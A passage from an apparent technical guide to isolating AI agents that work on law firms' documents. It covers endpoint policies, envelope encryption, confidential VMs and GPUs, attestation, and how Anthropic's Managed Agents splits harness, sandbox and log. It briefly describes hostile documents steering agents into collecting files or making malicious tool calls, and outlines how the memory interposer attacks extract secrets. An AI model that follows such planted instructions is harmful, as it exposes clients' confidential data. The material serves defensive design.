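3. The endpoint policy names only docagent-files. The request is for another bucket, so AWS refuses it, whoever owns the key.

The endpoint policy can only narrow access. According to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*, it does not override the rules on the user's identity or on the bucket, so a request has to satisfy those too. The operator can add a rule to the bucket that refuses any request that doesn't come through the endpoint. A thief who took the agent's credentials out of the microVM could not then use them to access the bucket. The rule also blocks the operator's own staff from accessing the bucket through AWS's web console.

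Operators with many buckets can use a policy that AWS publishes to permit all the buckets in their organisation. They have to add an exception for the AWS-owned bucket from which AgentCore loads container images, because the unmodified policy would probably stop some agents from starting. The endpoint works only for buckets in its own region. If the VPC also has a NAT gateway, requests to buckets in other regions leave through that gateway and bypass the endpoint policy, so the operator has to block them with the firewall.

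The policy does not separate Ashdown from Birch either, because both firms use docagent-files. If a mistake in the deployment's code gave Ashdown's session the credentials for Birch's folder, the endpoint would let the request through. The operator could give each firm its own deployment, subnet and endpoint, with a policy that names only that firm's folder. AWS allows 20 gateway endpoints per region by default. Customers can request a higher limit, but one VPC can have at most 255. A product with 300 law firms would therefore need at least two VPCs, and the operator would have to maintain 300 policies.

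S3 can enforce such a policy because AWS runs both the network and the storage service, and can see which bucket a request is for. Anthropic is in a similar position with its own sandbox and Files API. An operator doesn't have this control over an unrelated company's service, such as a site for sharing code. It can decrypt the traffic and check which account each request uses, if the service makes that visible. It can also send requests through a proxy that adds the right credentials outside the sandbox and rejects any others. If neither is possible, the operator has to block the service or accept that anyone with an account there could receive its customers' documents.

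## Encrypted volumes, keys and protection from the operator

Network rules limit where a session can send Ashdown's documents, but the documents stay on disk long after the session ends. A technician can remove a drive, an engineer can copy a volume, and the provider can reassign the storage to another customer. Operators encrypt volumes to guard against these risks, and the protection depends mainly on who can use the keys.

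### One key hierarchy for two firms

Suppose the document agent's operator gives each firm a volume, a virtual disk that keeps its contents between sessions. AWS's *API Ec2Configuration* documents such volumes for AgentCore agents that run on machines in the operator's own account. If one key encrypted every volume, each server would need a copy of that key, and a single captured server would expose both firms' data.

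Cloud providers use envelope encryption instead, with two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the contents of a volume, and a tenant key encrypts the firm's data keys. The tenant key stays inside a key service, which uses it only for callers who have permission. Write *E*(*k*, *x*) for *x* encrypted with the key *k*. The provider then stores two things for Ashdown's volume:

*E*(data key, documents) and *E*(tenant key, data key)

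A thief who copies both can't read either one without the key service. The key service only has to process a data key of a few dozen bytes, not the documents. Birch's volume is structured the same way but uses a different tenant key.

The operator has to request this arrangement. AWS creates a data key for each new volume under the key the operator names in KMS, its key service. If the operator names none, AWS uses the account's default key, which would protect both firms' volumes. Some AI services have only recently let customers choose the key. Until August 2025, customers of SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's service for training models on clusters of machines, had to rely on the service's own keys for cluster storage, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod now supports customer managed KMS keys for EBS volumes* (2025).

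### A volume from creation to deletion

When AWS creates Ashdown's volume, KMS ties the encrypted data key to the volume's identifier and will later decrypt it only for a request with the same identifier. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes what happens when the operator attaches the volume to a virtual machine:

1. The operator's software asks AWS to attach the volume. AWS checks that the caller may do so.
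2. AWS sends KMS the encrypted data key, together with a public key that belongs to one particular server.
3. KMS checks that the caller may also use Ashdown's tenant key, and decrypts the data key.
4. KMS encrypts the data key again with the server's public key and sends it over an encrypted connection.
5. The server's Nitro card, a separate board that handles disks, decrypts the data key. It keeps the key in temporary memory for as long as the volume stays attached.
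6. The guest finds what looks like an ordinary new disk. The card encrypts every block that the guest writes and decrypts every block that it reads.

AWS says these steps prevent its servers from using a customer's key unless that customer has recently authorised it. AWS's customer here is the document agent's operator, so these steps give Ashdown no independent control over the key.

A volume snapshot is a copy of the disk at one moment, and AWS encrypts it automatically if the volume is encrypted. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, a new volume made from an encrypted snapshot reuses the snapshot's data key unless the operator specifies a different KMS key. If the operator prepared one template disk and made both firms' volumes from its snapshot under the default KMS key, Ashdown and Birch would also share a data key.

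When Ashdown ends its subscription, the operator has to delete Ashdown's documents. Overwriting them is unreliable because the operator cannot directly access the provider's physical disks, and flash drives keep spare cells that ordinary write commands don't reach. The operator can instead destroy the tenant key, which makes every data key under it useless and the volumes and snapshots unreadable. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a July 2025 draft from the American standards institute, notes that destroying the key may be the only viable way to erase cloud storage. Separate keys also let a provider erase one customer's data from a drive shared by several customers.

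This works only if the operator encrypted everything before storing it and destroys every copy of the key. The first condition is easy to check on AWS, because nobody can turn on encryption for an existing volume. An operator with an unencrypted volume must copy the data to a new encrypted one and get rid of the old one by other means. Copies of the key are harder to track. Some operators keep keys in their own cluster of hardware security modules, which are devices built to store keys, and AWS warns that it does not remove deleted keys from that cluster's backups. In the final version of its guidelines, released in September, NIST (2025) clarifies when erasure may rely on keys managed outside the storage device.

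Destroying a key can take a fraction of a second, but AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days because a deleted key can't be recovered. KMS won't use the key during that time, but an administrator can cancel the deletion, so Ashdown's documents remain recoverable until the period ends. An attached volume also keeps working. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that the server already has the data key and doesn't need the tenant key again until the next attachment. The operator therefore has to detach the volume as well.

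None of this is possible with AWS's default key, which customers cannot delete. If the two firms shared a key the operator had created, deleting it would make Birch's documents permanently unreadable too.

### Five threats

Encryption works best against someone who steals a disk. The thief gets only unreadable data, whether the firms have separate keys or share one. According to an old answer on AWS re:Post's *Are i3 NVMe SSD drives encrypted by default?*, hardware in AWS's servers encrypts each built-in disk with a unique key and destroys the key when the customer's machine stops.

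A leaked snapshot is also less dangerous if it is encrypted. AWS's *How can I share an encrypted Amazon EBS volume* states that customers cannot make an encrypted snapshot public, which rules out the worst sharing mistake. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* explains that customers who share an encrypted snapshot with another account must also share its key. If each customer has a separate key, an engineer who mistakenly shares Ashdown's snapshot and key does not expose Birch's data, because Ashdown's key cannot decrypt Birch's snapshots.

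Suppose instead that the operator's software confuses two identifiers and attaches Ashdown's volume to a machine that serves Birch. Per-tenant encryption may not help, because the same software normally attaches volumes for both firms and so has permission to use both keys. KMS receives a request from a permitted caller with the correct volume identifier, so it decrypts the data key. To prevent this, the operator can create a separate role for each firm, with permission to use only that firm's key. Birch's role then cannot unlock Ashdown's volume unless the control plane assigns the wrong role or key.

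Encryption protects a volume only from those of the operator's staff who lack permission to use its key. An engineer who can use Ashdown's key can attach a copy of Ashdown's volume to his own machine and read everything on it. If each customer has a separate key, the operator can let an engineer fixing a problem for Birch use only Birch's key. KMS logs its use of keys, including the volume's identifier, but the entries record only that someone unlocked the volume, not which files they opened.

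Some hosted products let customers hold the key. Camunda sells software for automating business processes, and its *Key state behavior* warns customers that revoking their key makes their system inaccessible, and that Camunda cannot recover the data if they permanently delete the key. Ashdown could revoke such a key to lock its supplier out after a dispute. But the lockout may not take effect while volumes are still attached, and until Ashdown revokes the key, the supplier's machines decrypt documents whenever a session needs them.

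Encryption does not protect a volume's data from the running agent. Once the volume is attached, any program in the guest can read it, because the Nitro card decrypts each block without checking which program requested it or why. If a hostile document causes Ashdown's agent to collect every file about the sale, the agent receives them unencrypted. Encrypting the file system inside the guest has the same problem, because the guest must decrypt the files for the agent to work on them.

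### Copies outside the volume

Agents also create copies of what they read, many of which end up elsewhere. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that checks employees' financial records. Its embeddings, summaries and retrieved documents pass through several kinds of memory and storage, any of which could expose the records.

| Copy | What it may contain | Why deleting the volume's key can miss it |
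|---|---|---|
| Session logs | Prompts, tool calls and their results | The logging service has its own storage and keys |
| Vector index | Embeddings, often stored with the original passages | One index may serve several tenants |
| Agent memory | Notes and summaries from earlier sessions | A separate service often keeps it |
| Backups | Older versions of all of these | They may be in another account or region, under another key |

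For example, AWS says its setup module for AgentCore creates a separate log group for each agent's execution logs. If the associate's prompt appears in those logs, the prompt remains readable even after Ashdown's volume key is destroyed.

The operator can encrypt these copies under Ashdown's tenant key too, so that deleting one key erases everything. This is straightforward for backups and for logs that belong to one firm. A shared vector index is harder, because the search software usually has to compare unencrypted embeddings, and one key typically covers the whole index. Giving each firm its own index solves the problem but costs more. An operator with a shared index has to find and delete Ashdown's entries one by one, in the backups as well as the live copy.

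### Confidential virtual machines

While the associate's agent is working, Ashdown's documents are unencrypted in the virtual machine's memory. An ordinary hypervisor can read that memory because it controls the second page table and can map any guest page. A confidential virtual machine also protects the guest from the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host cannot access, so the host can read only ciphertext.

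The three main designs encrypt the guest's memory and also restrict the host's control over it, because with encryption alone a hostile host could still swap two pages or put back an old one.

| Technology | What restricts the host | What produces the attestation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | The processor checks a table that records which guest owns each page | A security processor on the same chip |
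| Intel TDX | A small Intel program, which the host cannot change, manages the second page table | Intel's software and hardware on the same machine |
| Arm CCA | Small trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, manages the second page table | The same firmware, with the platform's signature |

AWS's formally verified Nitro Isolation Engine also removes the page tables from the main hypervisor's control, but customers still have to trust a program that AWS wrote and runs.

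Ashdown would still depend on the host for processor time, disks and network connections. The host can stop the virtual machine at any time. It can also supply an old copy of the disk, such as one from before Ashdown screened a lawyer from the sale. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old copy decrypts correctly. Bodea and colleagues add a number from a trusted counter to each entry in an agent's long-term memory, so that an outdated version returned by the host can be detected.

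Confidential virtual machines also boot and access their disks more slowly. On Bodea and colleagues' server, one took about 18 seconds to boot, compared with 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine. The confidential machine completed 273,000 small disk reads per second, compared with 380,000 for the ordinary one.

### Attestation and the release of keys

Ashdown cannot tell from a distance whether its agent really runs in a confidential virtual machine or whether the operator only claims so. Attestation provides signed evidence from the hardware of what software the machine started with. Ashdown can keep its tenant key in its own key service and release a data key only in return for such evidence:

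1. Ashdown's key service sends the virtual machine a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It requests a report that contains the random number, a hash of the software it started with and a hash of its public key.
3. The hardware signs the report.
4. Ashdown's key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the software's hash with a version that Ashdown has approved.
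5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the data key and unlocks the volume itself.

Without the hash of the public key in the report, a dishonest host could pass on a genuine report but substitute its own public key, and Ashdown would send the data key to the host. Bodea and colleagues use a similar link between report and key to set up an encrypted connection with the user. They checked their protocol with an automated prover, assuming that the hardware's reports are sound.

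Unlike in AWS's attachment procedure, the data key now goes to the guest instead of the host's disk hardware. An engineer who copies the volume gets only ciphertext, even if he can administer every server. But someone at Ashdown has to decide which hashes to approve. The hash changes with every update, and nobody can tell from it what the software does. If the approved software lets the operator's support staff log in, they can still read the documents.

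The attestation evidence also covers only the software the agent started with. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that attestation doesn't prove that an agent is honest or that the measured software is still uncompromised. If the agent reads a hostile instruction an hour later, its program is unchanged, so a new report about its starting software will look the same.

### Confidential GPUs

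A confidential virtual machine protects only the main processor's memory. The hypervisor can still read the GPU's memory, which holds the model and every prompt it is working on. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has a confidential mode that prevents this. The virtual machine first requests an attestation report from the GPU, covering the GPU's identity and firmware. The two then agree on keys and encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU rejects host requests made outside this encrypted channel.

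Bodea and colleagues found that confidential mode reduced the model's throughput by less than 3 percent in a test with only one request per second. The delay before the first token changed proportionally more, rising from about 23 to 32 milliseconds, but users would hardly notice the extra 9 milliseconds.

Confidential mode protects prompts from the host but not from other tenants of the same model server. Bodea and colleagues' server combines several agents' requests in one batch, so a bug in it could mix up Ashdown's and Birch's cached text. If the document agent sends its prompts to an outside model provider, they are no longer protected there unless the provider also runs its servers in confidential mode and can prove it.

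### Many agents in one confidential virtual machine

The document agent's operator could give each session its own confidential virtual machine, but the 18-second start would be a problem for short tasks. AMD's technology also allows only about 500 of these virtual machines per host, so one host could not run the 1,000 sessions in the earlier example. Bodea and colleagues designed Omega to avoid both limits by putting many agents into one confidential virtual machine.

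SEV-SNP can divide a guest into privilege levels. In Omega's design, a small monitor runs at the highest level and checks the software as it loads. The next level holds the platform, which starts agents, stores their memory and connects them to the GPU. Agents and the model server run at the lowest level, with no direct access to the disk or network. An agent must request every tool call from the platform, which checks the request against rules that the agent cannot change.

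Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype of Omega with tasks on simulated websites and a model with 8 billion parameters. Starting an agent took about a tenth of a second. Each turn (one model call and action) took 5 to 20 percent less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine per agent, but 7 percent longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36 percent longer than with containers. Omega also used less than a tenth of the memory of separate confidential virtual machines.

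The 7 percent figure probably understates the overhead for an operator who uses microVMs today. The ordinary virtual machines in the test ran QEMU, and their time included 6.5 seconds to boot, whereas Firecracker starts in a fraction of a second. Compared with Firecracker, Omega's overhead might be closer to the 36 percent measured against containers. The results also leave out the time for measuring software. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and an agent 1.6, though Omega can reuse most of these attestations.

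The prototype did not yet include the privilege levels or the checked start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the levels would add at most 0.03 percent overhead, by timing a single switch between levels and counting how many switches an agent would need. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has tested whether the finished design would keep a hostile agent out of the platform.

Even when complete, the privilege levels would separate agents from the platform but not from each other. If Ashdown's and Birch's agents ran in the same confidential virtual machine, only the page tables that the platform sets up would keep them apart, much as an operating system separates ordinary programs. The firms would gain protection from the operator but lose the hypervisor's boundary between them. The operator could instead run all of each firm's sessions in a separate copy of Omega. But in the prototype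 each copy has a whole GPU to itself, so this would be about as expensive as a dedicated deployment.

Encrypted memory has no effect on what an agent does, so Omega restricts that with rules for tool calls. In tests of five kinds of attack, crafted inputs led to malicious tool calls 98 percent of the time without the rules and never with them. But Bodea and colleagues wrote the rules for the attacks they were testing, and one kind of attack failed only because the user had to confirm the action. The attacks also still disrupted the agent's work. With the strongest model, the agent made the right tool call in 81 percent of attacked tasks with the rules, 71 percent without them, and 99 percent when there was no attack.

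Abdollahi and colleagues' prototype moves enforcement of such rules into a second confidential virtual machine. On a development board, this lowered file-system performance and increased small-message delay by up to 15 percent each, and it cut network bandwidth by at least half.

### Attacks with physical access

Both designs exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical ones, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both use an interposer, a device the attacker inserts between a server's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail records the encrypted data on its way to memory and infers secrets from patterns in it. Battering RAM extracts secrets by making several addresses lead to the same place in memory.

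Both attacks exploit the same shortcut in how processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext *c* depends only on the key *K*, the physical address *a* and the data *m*:

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Suppose a program handling a secret key changes a value in memory when the next bit of the key is 1 and rewrites the old value when it is 0. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see whether the ciphertext changed, and so learns the key bit by bit.

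A processor could prevent this by mixing in a number that changes with every write. An older Intel technology for consumer processors did so and resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

The attacker has to install the interposer by hand, so neither Birch nor an engineer who administers the servers remotely can do it. If the document agent runs on rented machines, its operator's staff never touch the hardware, and only the cloud provider's technicians could attack Ashdown's virtual machine directly. So confidential virtual machines still protect Ashdown from most of the people it has reason to worry about.

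Attestation widens the problem, however. An attacker who extracts an attestation signing key from a server he owns may be able to forge reports for an unprotected machine. Ashdown's key service would then send its data key to that machine. A manufacturer's signature alone cannot rule this out, so Ashdown would also need to know whose building the server is in. *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the hardware's evidence, which means Ashdown would again have to trust the people who run the machines.

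## What separating control plane from data plane means and promises

Confidential virtual machines protect Ashdown's documents on computers that other people run. Ashdown could instead keep the documents on its own computers and let its supplier run only the control plane, the part of the service that creates and manages resources. Vendors now sell this arrangement as a security measure, but cloud companies first separated the control plane from the data plane to make their services more reliable.

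### From routers to cloud services

The terms come from network routers, as AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules, for example by sending everything for one range of addresses down one cable. The control plane creates and distributes those rules. If the control plane fails, a router can keep forwarding packets using the last rules it received.

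Cloud services divide their work between a control plane and a data plane. When a customer orders a virtual machine from EC2, the control plane finds a host with enough capacity, allocates a network interface, prepares a volume, generates credentials and adds the security group's rules. The running virtual machine belongs to the data plane. In S3, the control plane creates a bucket, and the data plane handles reads and writes of the files in it.

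Control planes are more likely to fail because they coordinate many steps, whereas AWS deliberately keeps data planes simple. According to AWS's *Data and control planes for zonal shift*, a control plane is optimised for consistent data and a data plane for availability. Consistency matters more in a control plane because giving two customers the same volume would do more harm than rejecting a request. Customers of a data plane mostly want it to keep working.

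AWS's *Static stability* describes the resulting design, in which the data plane keeps running on the state it already has when the control plane is unavailable. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* notes that EC2's control plane can fail or be shut off without affecting machines already running. If this happened, sessions on those machines could continue, but the document agent's operator could not add machines for lawyers who logged in later.

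AgentCore follows the same pattern, and AWS provides separate private endpoints for its two planes. The operator sends the agent's name, role, container image and network settings to the control plane, while the lawyers' requests go to the data plane. AgentCore can also start agents from snapshots. AWS's *microVMs* says that when the operator installs a new version, sessions already running on the old snapshot continue until they end, which can take up to eight hours.

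### Dividing a product between vendor and customer

AWS runs both planes of EC2. Some other vendors run the control plane in their own cloud account and the data plane in the customer's. Suppose Ashdown buys a database that is split this way. An administrator at Ashdown orders eight machines on the vendor's website, and the vendor's control plane starts them in Ashdown's account. The machines answer queries there, behind Ashdown's firewall and with Ashdown's encryption keys. The vendor receives only reports on software versions, load and errors.

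Anthropic offers programmers a similar arrangement. Cloud sessions of Claude Code normally run on Anthropic's machines, but Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes how they can run inside the customer's network instead. Developers still start the sessions from Anthropic's website and apps.

Customers buy products that separate the control plane from the data plane largely for confidentiality, which requires that their documents never reach the control plane. Reliability is a different goal, for which the data plane must keep working when the control plane is down. A product can be reliable in this sense without being confidential, for example if its data plane runs independently but copies every failed query to the vendor for debugging.

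If the vendor runs an agent's harness, the customer loses much of the reliability as well. An EC2 virtual machine needs nothing from the control plane while it runs, but a sandbox gets each new command from the harness and the model. When the vendor's service fails, the sandbox can finish its current command but receives no new ones.

The terms have also become less precise. Anthropic's guide to hosting its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, suggests a hosted service to customers who do not need their own "data plane", which there includes the harness. In November, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) invited customers to run their own "agent control plane", which also includes the harness. By AWS's definition, the harness belongs mostly to the data plane, because assembling a context from Ashdown's contracts is part of the work that Ashdown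 pays for. A vendor that keeps the harness therefore keeps part of the data plane, whatever it calls the harness.

### The security argument in four premises

A divided product is supposed to keep a customer's content away from the vendor, other tenants and outsiders. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Only commands and metadata, not content, cross to the control plane.
2. The workload does only what its owner configured.
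3. The workload's credentials reach only its own tenant's resources, and no control functions beyond a narrow interface.
4. The control plane is sound and assigns everything correctly.

Content here means documents, prompts and answers, and metadata means facts about the work, such as when a session started and how much memory it used. A narrow interface might let a workload fetch its next job and report the result, but not create users or delete volumes.

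The argument depends on all four. If Ashdown's contracts crossed to the control plane, the vendor's staff and anyone who broke into the vendor's systems could read them. A workload that did more than its owner configured could send the contracts out itself. If the credentials in Ashdown's workload gave too much access, anyone who took over the workload could open Birch's files or send commands to the control plane. And a faulty control plane could attach Ashdown's volume to Birch's machine.

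All four premises are plausible for the database. Its code determines what it sends to the vendor, and Ashdown can monitor the connection. For an agent, the first premise depends on where the harness and the model run. The second and third are less plausible because an agent's actions depend on what it reads. The fourth depends on the vendor in both cases.

### Where the harness runs

Some operators run the harness inside the sandbox. AgentCore's microVMs work this way, and so does the Agent SDK, which Anthropic describes as starting a long-lived process with its own shell, working directory and session files. AWS also offers a ready-made harness for AgentCore but warns that the harness adds no security layer between the caller and the microVM.

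This arrangement is simple, and the harness can edit files directly. But code that the agent writes runs next to the harness and its credentials, and may be able to change the harness's files. On AgentCore's persistent file systems, for example, file permissions have no effect because the agent is the only user in the microVM.

Alternatively, the vendor can run the harness on its own machines and connect it to a sandbox the vendor also hosts. The standard version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, works this way. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* states that each session gets a fresh Linux container as its sandbox.

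The vendor can also run the harness and let the customer provide the sandbox. Anthropic added this option in May, and in November it introduced another, in which the customer runs the harness as well. *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick, compares Anthropic's three versions.

| Where the harness runs | Example | Where commands run | Who stores the session's history |
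|---|---|---|---|
| In the sandbox | AgentCore microVMs, Claude Agent SDK | Beside the harness | The operator, if it saves the history |
| At the vendor | Managed Agents, standard version | Anthropic's containers | Anthropic |
| At the vendor | Managed Agents with self-hosted sandboxes | The customer's network, or a sandbox provider | Anthropic |
| In the customer's environment | Self-hosted Managed Agents | The customer's environment | The customer |

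VentureBeat points out that OpenAI added local execution to its Agents SDK in April but did not separate the agent loop from tool execution in this way.

### How Managed Agents works

Managed Agents entered public beta in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026). Customers pay $0.08 per hour of active session, plus the usual model price. At launch the service ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents*.

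In Anthropic's earlier design, with everything in one container, the failure of that container destroyed the session. Anthropic therefore separated the components:

- The session, Anthropic's term for the log of a run, sits outside the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic's software adds to the log but never rewrites it.
- The harness holds nothing that has to survive a crash.
- The sandbox is one tool among others for the harness, which sends it a name and an input and receives a string of text.
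- The vault stores the credentials for outside services.

If a sandbox fails, the harness passes the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude can request a new sandbox. If the harness fails, Anthropic starts another one, which reads the log and continues from the last event.

Suppose the document agent has to look up the seller in a company register that requires a password. Claude requests the search through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. A proxy receives the request with a token that identifies the session, fetches the password from the vault, calls the register and returns the result. The password never enters the sandbox or the harness, so a hostile document cannot make the agent disclose it, although the document might still induce the agent to run searches in the register.

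Anthropic limits the vault's protection to MCP tools and "supported API calls", according to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026), which advises checking any other service an agent uses.

Anthropic originally handled access tokens for code repositories differently. It used a repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox, then connected the token to that copy so that Git, the standard program for managing code, could exchange changes with the original. If the token was in Git's ordinary configuration file, other programs in the sandbox could have read it. By June, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), repository tokens were in the vault too.

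Moving the harness also made the agent respond sooner. In the old design, Claude could not begin a session, even one that needed no tools, until Anthropic had created a container, copied the repository into it, started the process and fetched pending events. Now Claude can start as soon as the harness has read the log. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the median time to the first token by about 60 percent. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5 percent of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90 percent.

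For example, a median wait of five seconds would have fallen to two, and a 95th-percentile wait of 30 seconds to less than three. The slowest sessions probably gained the most because they had the largest repositories to copy. These figures come from the vendor, and they measure speed, so they are not evidence that the separation makes an agent more secure.

### One comparison with the sandbox at Ashdown

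In the standard version of Managed Agents, content reaches the vendor because Anthropic runs the harness, the sandbox and the log. Self-hosted sandboxes are a better test of the first premise. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* promises that code execution and sensitive files stay within the customer's perimeter, and that "files and repositories don't leave". The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* reports this as Anthropic's claim.

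Suppose the document agent's operator builds its product on Managed Agents and lets Ashdown provide the sandbox. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the procedure. Ashdown's IT department runs a worker, a program that fetches jobs from a queue at Anthropic and executes them. When the associate asks for her comparison of indemnity clauses, the session might go like this:

1. The operator's application creates a session, and Anthropic puts it in the queue for Ashdown's environment.
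2. Ashdown's worker claims the session. It downloads the agent's skills, which are reusable instructions, and any notes that the agent saved earlier.
3. Claude runs on Anthropic's side and requests a list of the files in the deal folder. The worker posts back the file names.
4. Claude requests the text of the draft contract. The worker reads the file and posts the text.
5. Claude writes a program that extracts the indemnity clauses from ten past deals. The worker runs it and posts the clauses.
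6. Claude compares the clauses and writes a second program, which contains the differences and puts them in a spreadsheet. The worker runs it and saves the spreadsheet at Ashdown.

Nobody has copied a file to a disk outside Ashdown's network, but Anthropic has received the file names, the whole draft and the indemnity clauses of ten other deals. Its documentation states that tool inputs and outputs still flow to Anthropic so that the model can select the next action. The announcement's promise is therefore true of stored files but not of the text that the agent reads from them.

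Running code in the sandbox can reduce how much text reaches Anthropic. Suppose each of the 11 contracts has 30,000 words, 900 of them about indemnity. Sending all 11 in full would transfer 330,000 words. In the example, Anthropic receives the full draft and only the indemnity clauses from the other ten, for a total of 39,000 words. If Claude had extracted the clauses from the draft as well, the total would have been 9,900 words, or 3 percent of the full text. But the two firms are negotiating over these words, so they may be more sensitive than most of the rest.

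Content also travels in the other direction. The program in step 6 is a command, but it contains the differences between the clauses because Claude had to write them into it. The interface carries only a name, an input and a string, and any of these can include a sentence from a contract, so a filter could not reliably block content while letting commands through.

The first premise was reasonable for the database because nobody has to read Ashdown's contracts to order eight machines. An agent's commands, however, depend on what it reads. Claude has to read one clause before it can decide which to look up next, so whoever runs the model has to receive what the agent reads. An operator can fully meet the first premise only by running the model inside the customer's boundary too, for example by using an openly available model on the customer's own GPUs.

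Short of that, an operator could limit what reaches the control plane by filtering tool results at the worker, since they all pass through it. The operator could replace the parties' names with codes before the worker posts a result, or give Claude a tool that returns only a clause's number and length. Such a tool would work for counting and sorting, but Claude can't compare the meaning of two clauses without their wording.

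Private databases have the same problem. Anthropic's MCP tunnels connect agents to tools inside a customer's network through a gateway that makes only an outbound connection. Anthropic says the traffic is encrypted end to end, which protects it in transit. But if the agent searches Ashdown's database of past deals through a tunnel, Claude still has to read the rows that come back.

### What the vendor keeps

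Anthropic stores the history of every Managed Agents session until the customer deletes it, even when the customer provides the sandbox. Some companies have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not keep their requests to the model, but Anthropic states that these agreements do not cover Managed Agents unless the customer runs the whole service. Anthropic also lists the service as ineligible for use under HIPAA, the American law that protects health data, so a hospital would have a harder time adopting it than a law firm would.

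The log keeps earlier tool results by design, because a new harness needs them to take over from a failed one. The log also lets the harness remove passages from Claude's context and fetch them again later. A log of metadata alone would record that the agent had read the draft contract but not what the draft said, so the agent would have to read it again.

Anthropic's *Security model* says Anthropic also keeps the agent's long-term notes, including all earlier versions, and the sandbox gets only a working copy during a session. A feature called Dreaming reviews past sessions and notes on a schedule to find patterns and improve the notes. If the operator used it, software at Anthropic would process Ashdown's old conversations when no lawyer was working.

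Ashdown would therefore have to ask its supplier about deletion, even though the sandbox is in Ashdown's own building. Destroying the key to its disks would not erase the text in Anthropic's log.

### Running everything except the model

In the version Anthropic introduced as a private beta in November, the customer runs the Managed Agents server, its database and the workers, and keeps the credentials and history. Requests to the model go to Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, either directly or through the customer's own gateway.

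In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, Vonk (2026) compared the announcement with Anthropic's documentation but did not run the beta. Vonk observes that the announcement promises in its title agents "inside your security perimeter", although every model call leaves that perimeter. File contents, command output and web page text all go to the model's provider. The customer can restrict which hosts the agent contacts, but this does not limit what reaches the model.

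Vonk also lists what Anthropic still receives or controls if the customer uses its API directly. Each request carries three identifiers, for the session, the agent and the environment. They contain no names or content, but they encode when the customer's server created them, and no setting turns them off. These identifiers are metadata in the sense of the first premise, but the same request also contains the contracts.

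By default, Anthropic may also have another Claude model of its choice answer a request that a safety filter declines. Customers can turn this off, but if they leave it on, they are not notified of a switch and can discover it only by reading the session afterwards.

Moving the harness changes how often content leaves Ashdown and who stores it. A model call normally includes the conversation so far. If a task takes 30 calls and the agent reads the draft contract just before the third, a harness at Ashdown sends the draft out 28 times, unless it shortens the context. A harness at Anthropic receives the draft from Ashdown once but keeps it in the log. The repeated transfers are probably better for a law firm, because the history stays in its own database and a zero-data-retention agreement can cover the model calls.

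"Self-hosted" can also refer to someone else's computers. If the document agent's operator ran the November version, the database would be in the operator's environment and might hold the histories of both Ashdown and Birch. A customer can also run its sandboxes with a second vendor, since Anthropic supports several sandbox providers, including Modal and Vercel. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic notifies a control plane in the customer's Cloudflare account when a session starts. That control plane creates the sandbox and applies a separate egress policy to each session. With this setup, Ashdown's documents would be on Cloudflare's machines while the agent worked on them, and Anthropic would also have the text the agent read.

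### What the separation does achieve

The first premise fails for text that an agent reads, but the separation still protects text that no agent has read. Ashdown's archive may contain thousands of contracts, and the associate's session opened only 11. An attacker who stole Anthropic's logs would get what agents had read, along with the commands and answers, but could not search the rest of the archive. If a fully hosted product stored the whole archive, the same attacker might get everything.

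Commands also run under the customer's own rules. Ashdown can apply its existing firewall, monitoring and logging to the sandbox, and can block a connection without asking its supplier. The worker needs only outbound connections, so Ashdown doesn't have to open its network to requests from outside.

A self-hosted sandbox also does not share a host with other Anthropic customers' sandboxes. If Birch used the standard version and hostile code escaped from its sandbox, that code would not land on a machine running Ashdown's commands. The two firms would still share Anthropic's queue, harness and log service, where Anthropic takes responsibility for keeping tenants apart.

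The vault is the clearest improvement, because it keeps passwords away from code that the agent writes, wherever the sandbox is. Cloudflare and Vercel offer similar protection for sandboxes on their platforms by adding credentials to requests after they leave the sandbox. VentureBeat argues that the sandbox architecture changes the threat model and not just the deployment model. This is right about stolen credentials and where hostile code runs, but the architecture barely changes the vendor's ability to read what the agent reads.

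The worker needs only a limited credential. According to Daytona, a sandbox provider, the key for an environment lets a worker claim and stop sessions, report that it is still running, follow events and download skills, but only in that environment. Creating sessions requires a more powerful key, which Anthropic tells customers to keep off the worker's host because the agent's commands could read it there.

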